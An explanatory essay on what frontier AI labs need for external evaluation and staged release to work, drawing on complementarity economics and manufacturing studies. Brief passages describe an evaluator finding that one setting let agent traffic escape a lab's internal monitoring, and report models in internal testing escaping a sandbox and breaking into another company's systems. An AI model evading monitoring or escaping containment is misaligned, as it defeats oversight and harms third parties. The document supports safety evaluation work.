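# What an AI lab needs in place before external evaluation and staged release work

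## External evaluation, staged release and the arrangements around them

Companies building advanced artificial intelligence use external evaluation and staged release to find and limit the dangers of their models. In an external evaluation, people who do not work for the company assess its models, safeguards or safety practices. In a staged release, the company makes a model available in steps, each wider than the last, and decides between steps whether to continue, change something or stop.

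Outside evaluation is now partly a legal matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, cites two examples. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

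Whether external evaluation or staged release does much good by itself is debatable. Both may depend on supporting arrangements, meaning rules, roles, resources or systems inside or outside the company, such as an evaluator's right to read internal documents or an executive's authority to halt a launch.

### Labs and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The developer is whoever trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, but a firm that only builds a product on one of their models is not.

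Most of these labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the lab tests for and what it will do at stated thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-step process. Staff first measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help substantially in developing biological or chemical weapons. If it has, the framework requires mitigations, and staff then judge how well those work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment.

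Outsiders can check either step, but the frameworks give the lab considerable discretion over when to invite them. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

### What the outsiders examine

In most external evaluation so far, the lab has given evaluators access to a version of the model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and collect the answers. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's evaluation institute, AISI, describes the usual methods: automated question sets, tasks in which the model acts on a computer by itself, probing by human experts (red teaming), and studies comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. AISI planned to use these in tiers. Light automated tests would take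 a few days, a worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability would lead to several weeks of expert testing.

An external evaluation shows what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up at the time of testing. AISI thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a system as safe, but valued them as a check on company claims and as feedback on weak safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart found safety issues that developers then fixed.

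The main complaint about interface testing is that it often comes late and covers only the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before launch cannot catch harm that arises while the lab is using the model internally. It also cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo is an evaluator preparing to work inside labs, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't rest on its authority, because a model's outputs contain no record of who reads the alarms.

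In a second form of evaluation, the lab writes a report arguing that some risk is low, and outsiders judge the argument. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and anything less capable, posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw the report and some non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. For a separate review, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

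A verdict of this kind is about the argument, so a badly argued conclusion may still be true. A well-argued conclusion that is false is harder to deal with. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

Compliance audits check whether a company kept to a standard, either a law or the lab's own published policy. The annual audit in the Illinois law is of this type. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification (confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true) from evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation), and a compliance audit is mostly verification. Its value is therefore limited, since a lab that has promised very little can pass easily.

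The same authors use "frontier AI auditing" for a wider exercise that combines both activities and covers the whole organisation. It has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

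Embedded assessment is external evaluation done from inside the lab, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The first took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found, among other things, that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agent traffic, so that much of it would probably have escaped review. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It is hard to see how a tester with only API access could have found it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced further arrangements in autumn 2026.

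One engagement can combine several of these forms, and engagements also differ in purpose. Some outsiders confirm the lab's work, and others test its claims with their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum also counts outsiders who supply expertise or extra labor. For example, a biologist who writes test questions for a lab's safety team may greatly improve the tests without acting as a check on the lab.

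The phrase "external evaluation" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, both announce that independent experts evaluated their new model before launch. Alder gave a contractor five days with the finished model over an API, chose the topics, and kept the right to decide whether to release the results. It had already fixed the launch date. Birch gave a team of four people desks, access to monitoring logs and private interviews with staff for three months. The team can publish its findings subject to narrow redactions, and Birch's head of safety must respond to them before the launch. Both announcements are true, but Alder's evaluation could have found something alarming without changing anything.

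The terms evaluators work under in practice vary about as widely, even within one company. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish, while those in the highest have access similar to an employee's.

### Ways of staging a release

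The best-known early staged release was OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model released in four sizes, starting with the smallest. In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and held back the other three. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that larger models tend to write more reliably, which makes them better suited to misuse, and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the rest. The full sequence took nine months, during which OpenAI observed how people used GPT-2, worked with outside partners, and studied bias, misuse and the automatic detection of machine-written text. Staging by size assumes that a small model is a fair guide to a larger one, and this assumption fails when an ability appears only at the larger size.

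Staging by user group means releasing the same model to a gradually wider audience. Software engineers have long done this and call it canary release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for AI agents in which automated checks compare the system's behaviour with acceptance criteria as exposure grows. Certain signals, such as a data-leak alert or abnormal patterns of tool use, trigger a return to the previous version. The engineers choose these signals beforehand, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result during the launch.

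A lab can also stage a release by permitted capability. Everyone gets the model, but filters block certain uses, and the lab lifts the filters later or only for customers it has vetted. Brundage and colleagues mention developers that give particular customers systems with fewer guardrails, which stages release by both user group and capability.

The last kind of staging runs from internal use to public access. Labs use their models for their own research, coding and operations, often well before any customer sees them. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a separate evaluation for models the company does not plan to release, and takes their narrower availability into account. The reviewers objected that the company gave no proof in advance that its safeguards were sufficient.

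A lab that starts counting release stages at the first customer has no decision point covering internal use, however careful its later steps are. Models can cause harm outside the lab even at that point. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Every version of staged release is meant to make use of the pauses between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says this time is for watching for malicious use and researching possible harms, and that substantial research takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The paper also describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the model's weights (the file of trained parameters, which anyone can then copy and run) afterwards,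 but the weights leaked 12 days later. While a model sits behind an interface its developer controls, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses the established term "structured access" for providing a model through such an interface.

### The supporting arrangements

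Six kinds of arrangement come up repeatedly as things that external evaluation, staged release or both might need.

- Access covers the models, internal systems, logs and documents that evaluators can examine, and the time they have to do it.
- Candid staff are employees who will tell an evaluator what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said of such employees in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They tell you what you're missing."
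- Evaluator independence concerns who selects the evaluators, who pays them and who controls what they publish. Anthropic itself says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Control over publication can matter as much as money: in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
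- Decision rights are recognised authority to approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release. Evaluators rarely need to hold this authority themselves, but somebody who reads their findings presumably does.
- Monitoring and reversal are the means of noticing that a stage is going badly and of undoing it.
- Outside institutions include laws, regulators, insurers and bodies that accredit auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, so that audits do not decay into box-ticking.

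### Three possible answers

For each pairing of a practice with an arrangement there are three possible answers.

External evaluation may work without other arrangements around it. A tester with only API access can find a weakness in a safeguard and report it to the lab, which can then fix it without a law or board committee requiring it to. The fixes that followed government testing suggest that this does happen.

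A practice such as external evaluation may work alone but work better with a supporting arrangement, in which case economists would call the two complements. The Frontier Model Forum takes roughly this view of outside assessment, saying that it complements a lab's internal governance and does not replace it.

Or the practice may bring no net benefit until the arrangement is in place, which makes the arrangement a prerequisite. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to this position, saying that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Without the arrangement, the practice could even be worse than nothing. A reassuring report based on five days of testing might persuade customers or legislators to relax, and producing it would use up scarce evaluators' time.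 A lab might also use a cautious-looking first stage as an excuse to skip tests it would otherwise have run before launch.

In practice, the distinction that matters is between the second answer and the third. If an arrangement only adds value, a lab that has an evaluator ready but no agreed way to act on the findings should start anyway and build the rest as it goes. If the arrangement is a true prerequisite, starting without it would use up money and public trust on an exercise that cannot yet justify the loss of either. The answer may differ between forms of evaluation, since a review of a written risk report can do without many of the arrangements that an investigation of live monitoring systems needs.

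## Complements, prerequisites and substitutes

Economists have an exact test for complements, and it extends easily to prerequisites and substitutes. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the underlying theory from 1990 onward. According to Porter and Siggelkow, in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Milgrom and Roberts had noticed that American firms moving from mass production to lean manufacturing had to change many different activities to succeed. Their explanation was that many of these activities raised the value of the others. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) used the same idea to explain why foreign companies that copied single Japanese practices were so often disappointed.

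### The test for two practices

Take a lab that may or may not have external evaluation, and may or may not have a supporting arrangement, such as a rule that a named executive must answer the evaluator's findings before launch. Write 1 for present and 0 for absent, with evaluation first. Then f(1,0) is the value of evaluation without the rule, f(0,1) is the value of the rule without evaluation, and f(0,0) is the value of having neither. "Value" means the harm avoided minus everything the practices cost. The two are complements if

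f(1,1) − f(0,1) ≥ f(1,0) − f(0,0).

The left side is what evaluation adds at a lab that already has the rule, and the right side is what it adds at a lab that doesn't. If the two sides are equal, the practices are independent. Milgrom and Roberts count this case as complementary too, but in ordinary speech we'd call practices complements only if the left side were larger. If the left side is smaller, the practices are substitutes.

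Complementarity is symmetric. Rearranging the inequality gives f(1,1) + f(0,0) ≥ f(1,0) + f(0,1), which stays the same if the two practices are swapped. So if the rule makes evaluation more valuable, evaluation makes the rule more valuable by the same amount.

A prerequisite has to meet two conditions. The rule is a prerequisite for evaluation if

f(1,0) − f(0,0) ≤ 0 and f(1,1) − f(0,1) > 0.

The rule is a prerequisite if evaluation brings no net benefit without it and some net benefit with it. Every prerequisite is therefore a complement, but a complement need not be a prerequisite. If evaluation adds 5 at a lab without the rule and 20 at a lab with it, the rule is a complement, but a lab that lacks it should still start evaluating. If evaluation adds −5 without the rule and 10 with it, the rule is a prerequisite, and a lab that lacks it should wait. The rule makes a difference of 15 in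 both cases, so a lab can't decide whether to wait from a study that measures only this difference.

Unlike complementarity, which is mutual, a prerequisite can apply in only one direction. An outsider can't judge how well a lab monitors its AI agents without logs of what the agents did, but the lab can make good use of those logs on its own.

Milgrom and Roberts also use "prerequisite" in a stricter sense, for something without which an activity is impossible. In their example, a factory may need flexible equipment and a broadly trained workforce before it can widen its product line. Some access to the model is a prerequisite in this sense, because nobody can test a model they cannot query. Most disputes about external evaluation concern arrangements without which the evaluation is still possible but may be worthless.

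Two practices may complement each other and still not be worth adopting together. Porter and Siggelkow mention a study of American workplaces in which job rotation and self-managed teams reinforced each other, but each lowered productivity by itself, so the two together had no significant effect. To decide whether to adopt both practices, a lab has to compare the outcome with both, f(1,1), to the outcome with neither, f(0,0).

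The value of f also depends on whose benefit it measures. A lab deciding for itself will count the delay and embarrassment an evaluation may cause, but perhaps only part of the harm a bad launch would do to other people. An evaluation can therefore have positive value for the public and negative value for the lab. People who disagree about whether an arrangement is a prerequisite may be counting benefits to different people.

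The theory covers any number of practices. Let x and y be two bundles of practices, x ∪ y everything in either bundle, and x ∩ y what is in both. The practices are complements if f(x ∪ y) + f(x ∩ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y) for every choice of x and y. Mathematicians call such an f supermodular. The theory doesn't require the usual assumption in economics that firms can adjust their choices by tiny amounts and that the results change smoothly, so it suits yes-or-no decisions like whether to give an evaluator access.

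Milgrom and Roberts point out that one can check for complementarity two practices at a time, holding the others fixed, but has to repeat the check for every setting of the others. One safety practice and six supporting arrangements form 21 pairs, each with 32 settings of the remaining five, which makes 672 comparisons. There are 128 possible bundles, far more than there are frontier labs. Any claim about what external evaluation needs will therefore rest on a handful of these comparisons, together with reasoning about how one arrangement affects another.

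### An invented example of an evaluation with three weak steps

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production processes in which workers can make a mistake at any of several tasks. In the simplest form of such a model, output depends on the chance of success at each task, multiplied together. An external evaluation may work similarly, as the following invented example illustrates.

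Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and that finding and fixing it before launch would be worth 100. Let a be the chance that the evaluator sees the flaw, i the chance that the finding is reported undistorted, and d the chance that someone then acts on it. The evaluation costs 10, so its net value is

100 × a × i × d − 10.

All three chances start at 0.3, and the lab can raise any of them to 0.9. It can raise a by giving better access, i by giving up control over the evaluator's report, and d by naming someone who must respond. For now, we assume these improvements are free.

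| Chances raised from 0.3 to 0.9 | Value before the cost | Value after the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| One | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Two | 24.3 | 14.3 |
| All three | 72.9 | 62.9 |

A lab that makes only one improvement triples the value of its evaluation but still has a net loss. The same improvement adds 5.4 to that value if it comes first, 16.2 if it comes second and 48.6 if it comes third. All three together add 70.2, whereas the gains from making each one alone sum to 16.2.

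Whether any of the three improvements is a prerequisite depends on the other two. If two of the chances stay at 0.3, even certain success at the third step brings the value only to 9, which doesn't cover the cost. If two of them are at 0.9, the third only has to exceed about 0.12 for the value to cover the cost. So better access would be a prerequisite at a lab where one of the other two steps is weak, and only a complement at a lab where both are strong. Anyone who claims that evaluation requires better access should therefore say what else the lab has in place.

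The complementarity in this example comes entirely from the assumption that the factors multiply. That is reasonable if there is only one route from the flaw to the fix and a failure at any step blocks it. But if the evaluator can publish a finding that the lab's managers ignore, customers or a regulator may force a fix anyway, so the managers' willingness to act matters less. The formula also counts a failed evaluation only as 10 wasted, which leaves out the harm a falsely reassuring report could do.

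### Checks that replace one another

Safety practices can also be substitutes. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a lab's own tests catch 60% of serious flaws. An outside evaluator also catches 60%, and is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the lab did. Both miss the same 16% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. The outside evaluation adds 24 percentage points here, but would add 60 at a lab with no tests of its own.

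Those 24 points may be well worth paying for. If a missed flaw costs 100 and the evaluation costs 10, the lab should pay for the evaluation. Calling two checks substitutes means only that each is worth less when the other is present.

Much depends on whether the two checks are independent. If the evaluator uses the same question sets as the lab and misses the same flaws, the second check adds nothing. At the other extreme, an evaluator who caught everything the lab missed would add 40 points. That is still less than the 60 the evaluator would add if the lab did no testing, so two checks this good can't be complements if we count only the flaws they catch. Outside evaluation could still complement internal testing in other ways, for example if the lab's staff tested more carefully because they expected outsiders to review their work.

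Porter and Siggelkow give a commercial example of substitutes. As a firm improves its quality control, fewer customers receive faulty products, so spending more on after-sales service brings less benefit. External evaluation and staged release may also be substitutes, since the first small group of users can't run into a flaw that was caught before launch. But the lab could also learn from an evaluator's findings which warning signs to watch for during the first stage, and in that respect the two practices would be complements. Which effect is larger depends on the flaws and on how the lab uses the findings.

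### How a third practice can change the relation

Whether two practices are complements can depend on what else an organisation does. Porter and Siggelkow describe a clothing chain whose stores can order goods more often and whose warehouses can deliver them more often. Daily deliveries are worth little if stores order once a week but more if they order every day, so the two practices are complements. But this holds only if the stores have a system that tracks sales as they happen, because otherwise they lack the information to order daily.

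They also give a numerical example with three practices, A, B and C. Adopting any one yields 1, any two yield 3, and all three yield 6. Every pair passes the test. They then lower the yield from all three to 4. At a firm without C, A and B are still complements, because A adds 1 alone and 2 alongside B. At a firm with C, A and B are now substitutes, because A adds 2 without B but only 1 with it. Adopting all three is still the best choice.

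Evidence from one lab may not apply to another. Suppose an external evaluation achieves little at a lab whose safety team has no say over launches, and the evaluators conclude that independence from the lab would have helped. At a lab whose safety team can stop a launch, independence might help more, because the team can act on a candid report. It might also help less, because the team may already be finding and fixing the problems independent evaluators would report.

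### Why improving one thing at a time can fail

Researchers who study organisations often picture combinations of practices as a landscape, where each point is a combination and its height is how well an organisation with that combination performs. A peak is a combination that any single change would make worse. If no practice affects the value of another, there is one peak, and a firm can reach it by improving its practices one at a time. If practices interact, there may be several peaks of different heights.

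Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, simulated organisations moving over such a landscape. Porter and Siggelkow explain how models of this type work. A firm makes N yes-or-no choices, and each choice's contribution to performance depends on that choice and on K others. The computer draws the contributions at random and averages them to get the firm's performance. In the early versions, simulated firms explored by changing individual practices at random. A firm that keeps only the changes that help will climb to a nearby peak and stay there, even if a much higher one exists elsewhere. Levinthal writes that the peak an organisation finds "is influenced by its starting position". He also found that tightly coupled organisations, whose practices interact strongly, often failed when conditions changed.

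The example with three weak steps becomes such a trap if each improvement costs 8 and has no other use. A lab with no evaluation and none of the improvements stands at 0. If it starts evaluating, it falls to −7.3. One improvement takes it to −9.9 and a second to −1.7. It comes out ahead only with the third, at 38.9. Starting with an improvement instead of the evaluation doesn't help, because the lab then pays 8 for something it isn't using. A manager who reviewed the results after each step would have good reason to stop, and might conclude that external evaluation doesn't work.

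Milgrom and Roberts describe the same danger in general terms. An organisation may perform worse than before until every feature of the new pattern is in place, and the poor early results may lead it to abandon a sound plan. They add that organisations often have to reform piecemeal anyway, because coordinating many changes at once is hard.

The trap disappears if the improvements' other benefits cover their costs. Suppose better internal records save the lab 8 in ordinary engineering work, and naming someone to respond to safety findings saves another 8 by settling internal disputes faster. The lab can then make both improvements at no net cost, and starting evaluation brings an immediate net benefit of 14.3. So the case for adopting several arrangements together (discussed later, along with the order of adoption) depends partly on how useful each one is without outside evaluation.

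The simulations are also limited because the computer assigns the contributions at random, so the modeller can't control the mix of complements and substitutes in the landscape. When Porter and Siggelkow studied landscapes made up entirely of complements, stronger interactions sometimes made the landscape smoother. A lab whose practices depend strongly on each other therefore won't necessarily get stuck.

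### What it costs to misjudge an interaction

A lab deciding what to adopt has to guess how strongly its practices affect one another. Siggelkow (2002), in *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes*, examined what happens when the guess is wrong. In his model, a manager decides how much to invest in two activities, A and B, and the payoff is

V = A + B + αAB − A² − B².

The squared terms are costs. The number α is the strength of the interaction, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The manager believes it is α + δ, makes the choices that would be best if that were true, and then receives the payoff that the real α produces. Compared with a manager who knows α, the loss is

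δ² / [(2 − α)(2 − α − δ)²].

Suppose the manager's estimate is too high by 0.5. If the activities are complements with α = 0.5, the mistake lowers the payoff by 0.17, a quarter of the best possible payoff. If they are substitutes with α = −0.5, it lowers the payoff by 0.025, about 6% of the best possible payoff. With complements, the error compounds because investing too much in A makes B look more valuable than it is, so the manager also invests too much in B, which in turn makes A look better. With substitutes, investing too much in A makes B look less valuable, which brings the investment in B back toward the right level.

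Siggelkow also considered managers who ignore the interaction completely, as a lab might if it planned its evaluations and its launch procedure in separate departments. The loss is again greater for complements, at 0.25 with α = 1 compared with 0.083 with α = −1. This is only because the best available payoff is also three times as large with α = 1. By the same formula, the manager loses a quarter of that payoff in both cases.

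Milgrom and Roberts found that, when practices are complements, random errors in carrying out a plan do less damage if everyone makes the same error. Siggelkow later found the reverse for errors of belief. If two managers each control one of two complementary activities and both misjudge how the activities interact, it is better for them to be wrong independently than to share one mistaken view. This is a reason not to leave a lab's whole safety plan to one person's idea of how the parts fit together.

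These results all come from one formula in which payoffs change smoothly, and Siggelkow warns that they may not hold when payoffs jump. A decision to launch or hold back a model is a jump, so the formula gives a lab reason to study suspected complements closely but no usable estimate of the loss from a mistake.

### When the missing partner is a law

A lab chooses how much access to give evaluators, but it takes liability law as given. In Milgrom and Roberts's theory, access is therefore a choice variable, and the law is a parameter that affects the value of the lab's choices. The same test for complements applies to both, so evaluation and liability law are complements if evaluation is worth more in a country that has the law.

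This is an instance of institutional complementarity, a concept associated with the economist Masahiko Aoki, who studied Japanese firms, and with the political economists Hall and Soskice (2006), in *Variedades del capitalismo*. A standard example is long-term employment and patient finance. A company can more easily keep a promise of lasting jobs if its banks will keep lending to it through a bad year than if it must show a profit every quarter.

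Milgrom and Roberts similarly argued that the practices of Japanese firms suited one another and also suited Japan's legal, political and regulatory environment after the Second World War. A foreign company that copied the practices would still be operating in a different environment.

The distinction affects who has to act. If external evaluation needs a decision right inside the lab, the lab's board can create one. But only a legislature can pass a liability law, so if external evaluation needs one, the lab can't follow advice to adopt the two together and has to decide what to do in the meantime.

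A change in the law can also alter practices it doesn't mention. Milgrom and Roberts show that when practices are complements, anything that favours one of them makes it worth doing more of the others, and each increase then raises the value of the rest. If a government subsidised outside audits, a lab would have more reason to keep good internal records, and better records would make the audits more useful.

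### Practices that merely occur together

Even if most labs that use outside evaluators also release their models in stages, this doesn't by itself show that the two practices support each other. A law might require both, or large labs might be able to afford both and small labs neither. Labs may also copy each other without knowing what either practice achieves. The inference would be sound if labs knew what each practice was worth to them and chose accordingly, and if nothing else led them to adopt both.

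The assumption that organisations choose well is disputed. Organizations and Markets' *Athey on Organizational Complementarities* (2007) contrasts it with theories from sociology and organisational behaviour. In one, firms change slowly and those poorly suited to their environment do not survive. In another, the "garbage can" theory, people inside an organisation may be systematically wrong about the costs and benefits of its practices. If the garbage can theory is right, we can learn little about what works from the practices labs adopt.

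The opposite mistake is also possible, because strong complements may rarely occur together if most organisations are stuck with neither. To find out whether two practices are complements, we need to compare outcomes at labs with both, with only one and with neither. The next section describes how firms have fared in such comparisons.

### What would refute a claim of this kind

A sceptic may object that everything in an organisation depends on everything else, so no evidence could disprove the claim that evaluation needs supporting arrangements. If an evaluation fails, the claim's defenders can always name something that was missing, and if it succeeds, they can say that any arrangement that seemed to be missing must have existed informally.

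*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (Ennen and Richter, 2009) reviews 73 empirical studies of complementarity in organisations and observes that the theory gives little guidance about which practices are complements. It also suggests that when a study fails to find an expected complementarity, the researchers may not yet have understood all the factors at work. That may often be true, but if every such failure can be excused this way, the theory makes no testable predictions.

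The claim that everything depends on everything is of little use to a lab. Porter and Siggelkow give computerized accounting as an example of a practice that suits practically every firm whatever else it does, but concede in a footnote that it assumes staff who can use computers. Anyone who looks hard enough can always find such a dependence. A dependence matters for a decision only if the required condition is sometimes missing and its absence changes the value of the practice enough to change the decision.

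Specific claims can be tested. For example, the claim that an external evaluation is worthless unless the evaluators have access to a lab's internal systems implies that f(1,0) − f(0,0) is never positive. It would be refuted by one well-documented case in which evaluators without such access found a flaw the lab would otherwise have missed, and prevented more harm than the exercise cost. The flaws that developers fixed after government testing could provide such a case, if the testers had only an API and the lab's own staff would not have found them in time.

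The claim that an arrangement is a prerequisite for a practice is stronger than the claim that the two are complements, so it is easier to refute. A comparison between two labs that lack the arrangement, one with the practice and one without, can refute it if the practice still helps. Refuting the complement claim requires comparing all four combinations of arrangement and practice, because one has to show that the practice adds no more where the arrangement is present than where it is absent.

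Showing that something is a prerequisite takes evidence from cases that had it as well as cases that lacked it. If evaluations without internal access keep failing, access may be the prerequisite, but evaluations with access may fail too, perhaps because nobody acts on the findings. Someone who wants to show that access is the prerequisite also has to find evaluations that had it and worked, at labs that were otherwise similar.

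Before they look at the results, people have to agree on what counts as internal access, which benefits they will count and over what period. Otherwise, if an API-only evaluation succeeds, someone defending the claim that evaluators need internal access can say that an engineer answered some questions by email, and that this was internal access after all. Narrowing a claim after a counterexample is legitimate as long as the narrower claim can also be refuted. For example, "evaluators need internal access" could reasonably be narrowed to "evaluators need internal access to find flaws in a lab's monitoring", which an outsider could refute by finding such a flaw through the API alone.

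## How firms have fared with single practices and with bundles

There are far more manufacturers than frontier labs, and since the 1990s economists have measured what happened when manufacturers changed one practice or many. Most of these studies track output or profit, which are easier to measure than avoided disasters. They still give some idea of how often practices that seem to belong together make each other more valuable.

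### Steel finishing lines

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) compared 36 steel finishing lines at 17 companies. A finishing line unwinds a coil of thin sheet steel and coats it for products such as car bodies. The lines had nearly the same machinery and product, so differences in how managers treated workers had a good chance of showing up in the productivity figures.

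The researchers sorted the lines into four systems. Under the traditional one, workers had narrow jobs, strict rules, hourly pay and close supervision. The most innovative system combined careful hiring, problem-solving teams, job rotation, incentive pay, information sharing, extensive training and job security. The "communications" and "high teamwork" systems fell between these two. Shaw (2004), in *The Human Resources Revolution*, reports that productivity was 1.4% higher than on the traditional lines under the communications system, 3.2% higher under high teamwork and 6.7% higher under the most innovative system.

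The gains get larger at each step, as they would if the practices were complements. But the steps may not be the same size, so the three figures don't establish that they are. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) addressed the question more directly in an earlier version of the study. From visits to 26 plants, they concluded that adopting single practices in isolation had no effect on productivity. If that is right, each practice works only when the rest of the bundle is in place. With so few plants, though, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

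Shaw describes a worker who notices a surface defect on the steel. In a traditional mill, he calls the supervisor or does nothing and lets the line run. To deal with it himself, he needs training to know the options, shared information to know whether the current customer would reject the steel, and teamwork to know which colleagues can help. If he lacks any one of these, he probably has to call the supervisor. The researchers also recorded who talked to whom on some of the lines. Workers under innovative systems talked to most of the other people on their line, including those on other shifts, while workers on traditional lines talked to far fewer. Shaw concedes that these data can't prove that whole bundles increase communication more than single practices do.

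Many mills did without the full set of practices even though it worked well. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) found that the youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices. The only older lines that had them were ones that had closed for a time and reopened under new owners. Ichniowski and Shaw suggest that switching is hard, partly because a mill has to find out about the practices and overcome the resistance of managers and workers used to the old ones. They think the older lines would have gained as much as the others once they had switched. A firm may therefore do better to keep its old practices even when the bundle would work better once in place. By the same reasoning, a new AI lab might find it easy to give evaluators access to its logs from the start, while an older lab would have to rebuild its systems and win over its engineers.

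### Single practices that worked

Despite the steel results, a single change can sometimes achieve a lot. *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009) describes Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, whose workers replace car windshields at customers' homes. When Safelite switched from paying by the hour to paying by the windshield, output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from people working harder, and the rest came from faster workers replacing slower ones who left.

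Safelite's installers each worked alone, so the company had no teams to reorganise when it began paying them by the windshield. But it needed to know how many windshields each person had fitted, and it had just introduced software that recorded this. The pay scheme appeared to work by itself because the software was already there. Similarly, an external evaluation that seems to succeed without supporting arrangements may depend on something the lab already had in place.

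A practice's effect may also depend on something no manager would list as a practice, such as friendships among workers. Ichniowski and Shaw also describe a study of 142 fruit pickers on a farm that had paid workers according to how much they picked relative to others in their group. When the farm switched to a fixed rate for each unit picked, average productivity rose by 58%. The largest gains came from pickers who worked beside friends. They had held back under the old scheme because picking faster would have reduced their friends' pay.

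How much a practice helps can also depend on the work. Steel minimills melt scrap and roll it into bars and beams. Over about five years, the share of 34 minimill lines with problem-solving teams rose from roughly a tenth to a half, and productivity rose after lines adopted teams. All of the lines making the most complex products adopted teams, compared with 23% of those making the simplest. The complex lines also gained more than lines making simple products such as plain reinforcing bar, which have fewer problems for a team to solve.

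According to Shaw, the minimill managers introduced teams only where incentive pay already existed, and teams then made incentive pay more effective. Incentive pay may therefore be a prerequisite for teams, but if no mill had teams without it, nobody could observe how such a mill would have done. The only evidence is that the managers presumably expected it to do badly, and they may have been right. The same problem would arise if every lab that invited evaluators had first appointed someone to answer them.

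Bundles can also do harm that the usual measure of success misses. Frick, Goetzen and Simmons (2013), in *The hidden costs of high performance work practices*, followed 25 production units in a German steel plant from 1992 to 2001. Teamwork and performance pay encouraged workers to produce more steel of lower quality, which would have looked like success to anyone who measured only tonnage. A lab that rewarded its safety staff for the number of evaluations completed might likewise get more evaluations of lower quality.

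### Surveys of many firms

Studies of one industry can't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. In *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, Whittington, Pettigrew and colleagues (1999) surveyed European firms about changes they had made between 1992 and 1996 to their structure, processes and boundaries with other firms. Piecemeal changes brought little benefit, except for those in information technology. The few firms that adopted the full set of changes performed well.

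Information technology was the exception, as it apparently helped a wide range of firms regardless of their other practices. The evidence for the full bundle is weaker because few firms adopted it, and those that did may have excelled for other reasons.

Reviews of many studies depend less on any one group of firms. Ennen and Richter searched the 1988 to 2008 issues of 80 leading journals, and asked other academics for unpublished work in case journals had been rejecting studies with null results. Of the 73 studies they kept, 44 tested for interactions between two or three particular factors, and 29 compared whole systems of practices.

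| What the study found | Two or three factors | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity throughout | 19 | 24 |
| A mixture | 20 | 4 |
| No complementarity | 5 | 1 |

The results differ most for workplace practices such as training, job rotation and incentive pay. Three of the studies each tested between four and ten pairs of practices and found only one complementary pair. Three others looked at much the same practices in bundles and concluded that the bundles raised performance.

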